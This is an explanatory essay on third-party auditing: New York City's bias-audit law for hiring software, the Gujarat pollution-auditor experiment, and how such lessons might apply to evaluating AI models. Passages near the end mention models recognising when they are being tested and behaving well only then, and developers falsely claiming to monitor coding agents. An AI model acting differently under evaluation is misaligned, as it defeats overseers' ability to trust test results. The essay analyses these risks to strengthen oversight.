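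The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

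The ratio depends heavily on whose data the auditor has. Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The women's ratio would be 0.71 if all 40 were women and 0.93 if all 40 were men, but an auditor who leaves them out reports 0.8 either way. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

If the software gives scores, the auditor compares what share of each group scores above the median. This can also mislead, because an employer that interviews only the top 5% could see almost no women even if men and women are equally likely to score above the median.

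The law sets no minimum ratio. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, DCWP's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with this law, although it might lose a discrimination case under another law. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Auditors may leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice.

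### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found that 18 employers (less than 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (just over 3%) had posted notices for applicants.

These numbers don't prove widespread violations, because DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Suppose two companies use the same software to score applicants. One interviews only the 20 highest scorers, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to give the score and the interview equal weight, so it probably doesn't need one. If neither posts an audit, an applicant looking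 at their websites can't tell which company has broken the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, about 16 months, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. Some of that software makes no automated judgements, so the gap doesn't measure violations either. As far as the researchers could tell, the city keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on work that a central register would have made easy.

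The audits that employers published mostly showed favorable results. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8 in the 13 different audit reports that Wright's team collected. The software may have been that fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law didn't cover it, before anyone saw the audit. Both teams worked from published documents, so they couldn't recalculate the ratios from the employers' records.

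### How well the city checked

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the agency. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, reports 12 test calls and two complaints in two years. With so few calls, the 75% is a rough figure, but the near absence of complaints clearly didn't show that employers were complying.

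DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these might not be violations, but such a large difference suggests that the first review was superficial. DLA Piper reports that DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that DCWP had acknowledged its limited technical expertise and had arranged to get help from that office.

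DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it. No later review of the agency's enforcement appears to be public, so it is unclear how much has changed.

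Some of the law around the rule has changed. In the same month as the Comptroller's report, New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims over practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers now take a greater risk if they ignore a poor impact ratio, but also if they publish it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Connecticut's law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's rule but requires notices instead of bias audits.

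### Factories that chose and paid their auditors

Gujarat's High Court created an audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

On paper, Gujarat's audit system had stronger safeguards than the Illinois law on AI audits. The regulator certified auditors and had to recertify them every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

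But the factory still chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency could expect to win others, much as credit rating agencies did before 2008. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) per audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking them all.

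To check how honest the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements unannounced. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% were above the limit. The auditors apparently chose readings that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

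### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a reform and tested it in 2009 and 2010. The test covered all 473 factories that needed these audits in two industrial regions. A lottery assigned about half to the new system, and the rest kept the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

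| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lottery |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Routine repeat measurements | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings within the limit in a final survey | 57% | 60%, a difference that could be due to chance |

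False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the drop.

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be larger than the legal limit itself. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

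The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times. A factory slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and more truthful audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

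The reform did not make more factories submit audits. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group submitted none, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Some had closed or changed their products, but others took the risk of not submitting one. New York has a similar problem with missing audits, which better auditors alone can't solve.

### What the experiment can't separate

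The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so they can't say how much each contributed. The lottery prevented factories from choosing a lenient auditor. Central payment meant that an auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing the factory. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off, and the repeat measurements made them more likely to be caught misreporting. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. For example, if factories had still chosen their auditors, a few repeat measurements might not have stopped auditors from being lenient to win business.

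There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution levels at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for all these auditors at once, so another change at that time could have caused the rise. The repeat measurements also seem to have improved accuracy. When engineers began checking factories in the old system near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate in that system too.

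The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might learn to bribe the engineers who repeated the measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They stress that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

### How far this carries over to AI

The auditors in the experiment measured a physical quantity that has a legal limit. Two engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers. If an auditor reports 140 and another engineer measures 400 ten days later, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied.

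Many safety tests of AI models don't work like this. If one evaluator finds that a model can't write a working attack and a second finds that it can, the second may simply have written better prompts. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested in one case but not the other. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's result could lead auditors to use the method they expect the second to use, even if it is a poor one. The Gujarat method would be easier to apply to claims that can be checked against records, such as whether staff reviewed every alert, or to fixed tests that anyone can rerun on a stored version of the model. Developers would have to keep old versions and logs long enough for a second team to use them.

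The small number of qualified evaluators is another obstacle. More than 30 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models in depth, and they need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation, as in financial auditing. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluator, and a fund that all large developers pay into could cover the fees.

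Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. But they also argue that the basic conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and in 2013 they knew of no market that worked differently. This second argument does not depend on what the auditor measures. AI developers are richer than small textile factories and have more to gain from a favourable report, so the pressure on their auditors could well be stronger. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI auditors, however, so it isn't known how often they skew their findings.

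### When a false claim doesn't pay

The value of later checks depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that anyone checks a claim, the chance *d* that the check detects a false one, the loss *L* to a company that gets caught, and the gain *G* from making the claim. A false claim doesn't pay if

p × d × L > G.

Suppose a developer falsely claims to monitor everything its coding agent does, saving the $2 million a year that monitoring would cost. A regulator checks 20% of such claims each year and detects 60% of the false claims it checks. The developer then has a 12% chance of getting caught in any year, so the loss from getting caught has to exceed $16.7 million before honesty is cheaper. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be far too low on its own, because the expected fine would be only $120,000. If the regulator checked every claim, a loss of just over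 $3.3 million would be enough.

In New York, better checks would greatly increase the fine an employer can expect for breaking the rule. An employer that breaks it for a whole year can be fined up to $547,500. If DCWP inspected 5% of employers each year and caught 1 in 17 violations, the rate at which it found the potential problems the Comptroller identified, the expected fine would be about $1,600, which is probably less than an audit costs. If DCWP caught every violation at the employers it inspected, the expected fine would be about $27,000, with no more inspections and no change in the law.

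Very large penalties can fall on honest developers, because checks sometimes go wrong. Suppose the regulator's test wrongly fails 5% of true claims. With a 20% chance of a check and a loss of $16.7 million, an honest developer would face an expected loss of about $167,000 a year. The regulator could require a second independent failure before it imposes a penalty. It would then penalize only 0.25% of the true claims it checks, but it would catch only 36% of the false ones, and the loss needed to deter a false claim would rise to about $28 million.

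The formula also assumes that the company knows its claim is false and calculates what it can get away with. A company that sincerely believes its broken monitor works won't respond to a larger fine.

### What a passed audit proves

Passing an audit makes a claim more believable, but how much more depends on the share of claims that were false to begin with. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, an audit that catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly fails 5% of the true ones will pass 80 false claims and 760 true ones. About 9.5% of the passed claims (80/840) are then false. If half of the claims had been false, about 30% of those the same audit passed would be false.

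A second audit of the 840 claims can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Stage | False claims left | True claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one audit | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| After a second, fully independent audit | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| After a second audit that shares one blind spot with the first | 50 | 722 | 6.5% |
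| After a second audit that reuses the first auditor's evidence | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

In the third row, the second auditor collects new evidence and has a fresh 60% chance of catching each false claim. The fourth row assumes that neither auditor can detect 40 of the false claims, perhaps because the models recognise every test of that kind and behave well during it. Each auditor catches 75% of the other false claims, so the first audit still catches 60% overall, but repeating the audit never reveals the 40 hidden ones. In the last row, the second auditor reads the first auditor's files and reaches the same conclusions unless the first made an error in reasoning, so the second audit adds little assurance.

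If the engineers' measurements in Gujarat were correct, about 34% of the readings that auditors passed under the old system were over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new one. A regulator reading the reports would have seen the same kind of document under both systems.

Auditing every claim a second time is expensive, and repeating only a random 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, directly removes few false claims. Of the 840 claims that passed, the second auditor would examine 168, find about 10 of the 80 false ones and leave the share of false claims at about 8.6%. Most of the benefit comes from how auditors and companies behave when they know any claim could be rechecked. If a bad result on a repeat check has no consequences for them, most of that benefit disappears.
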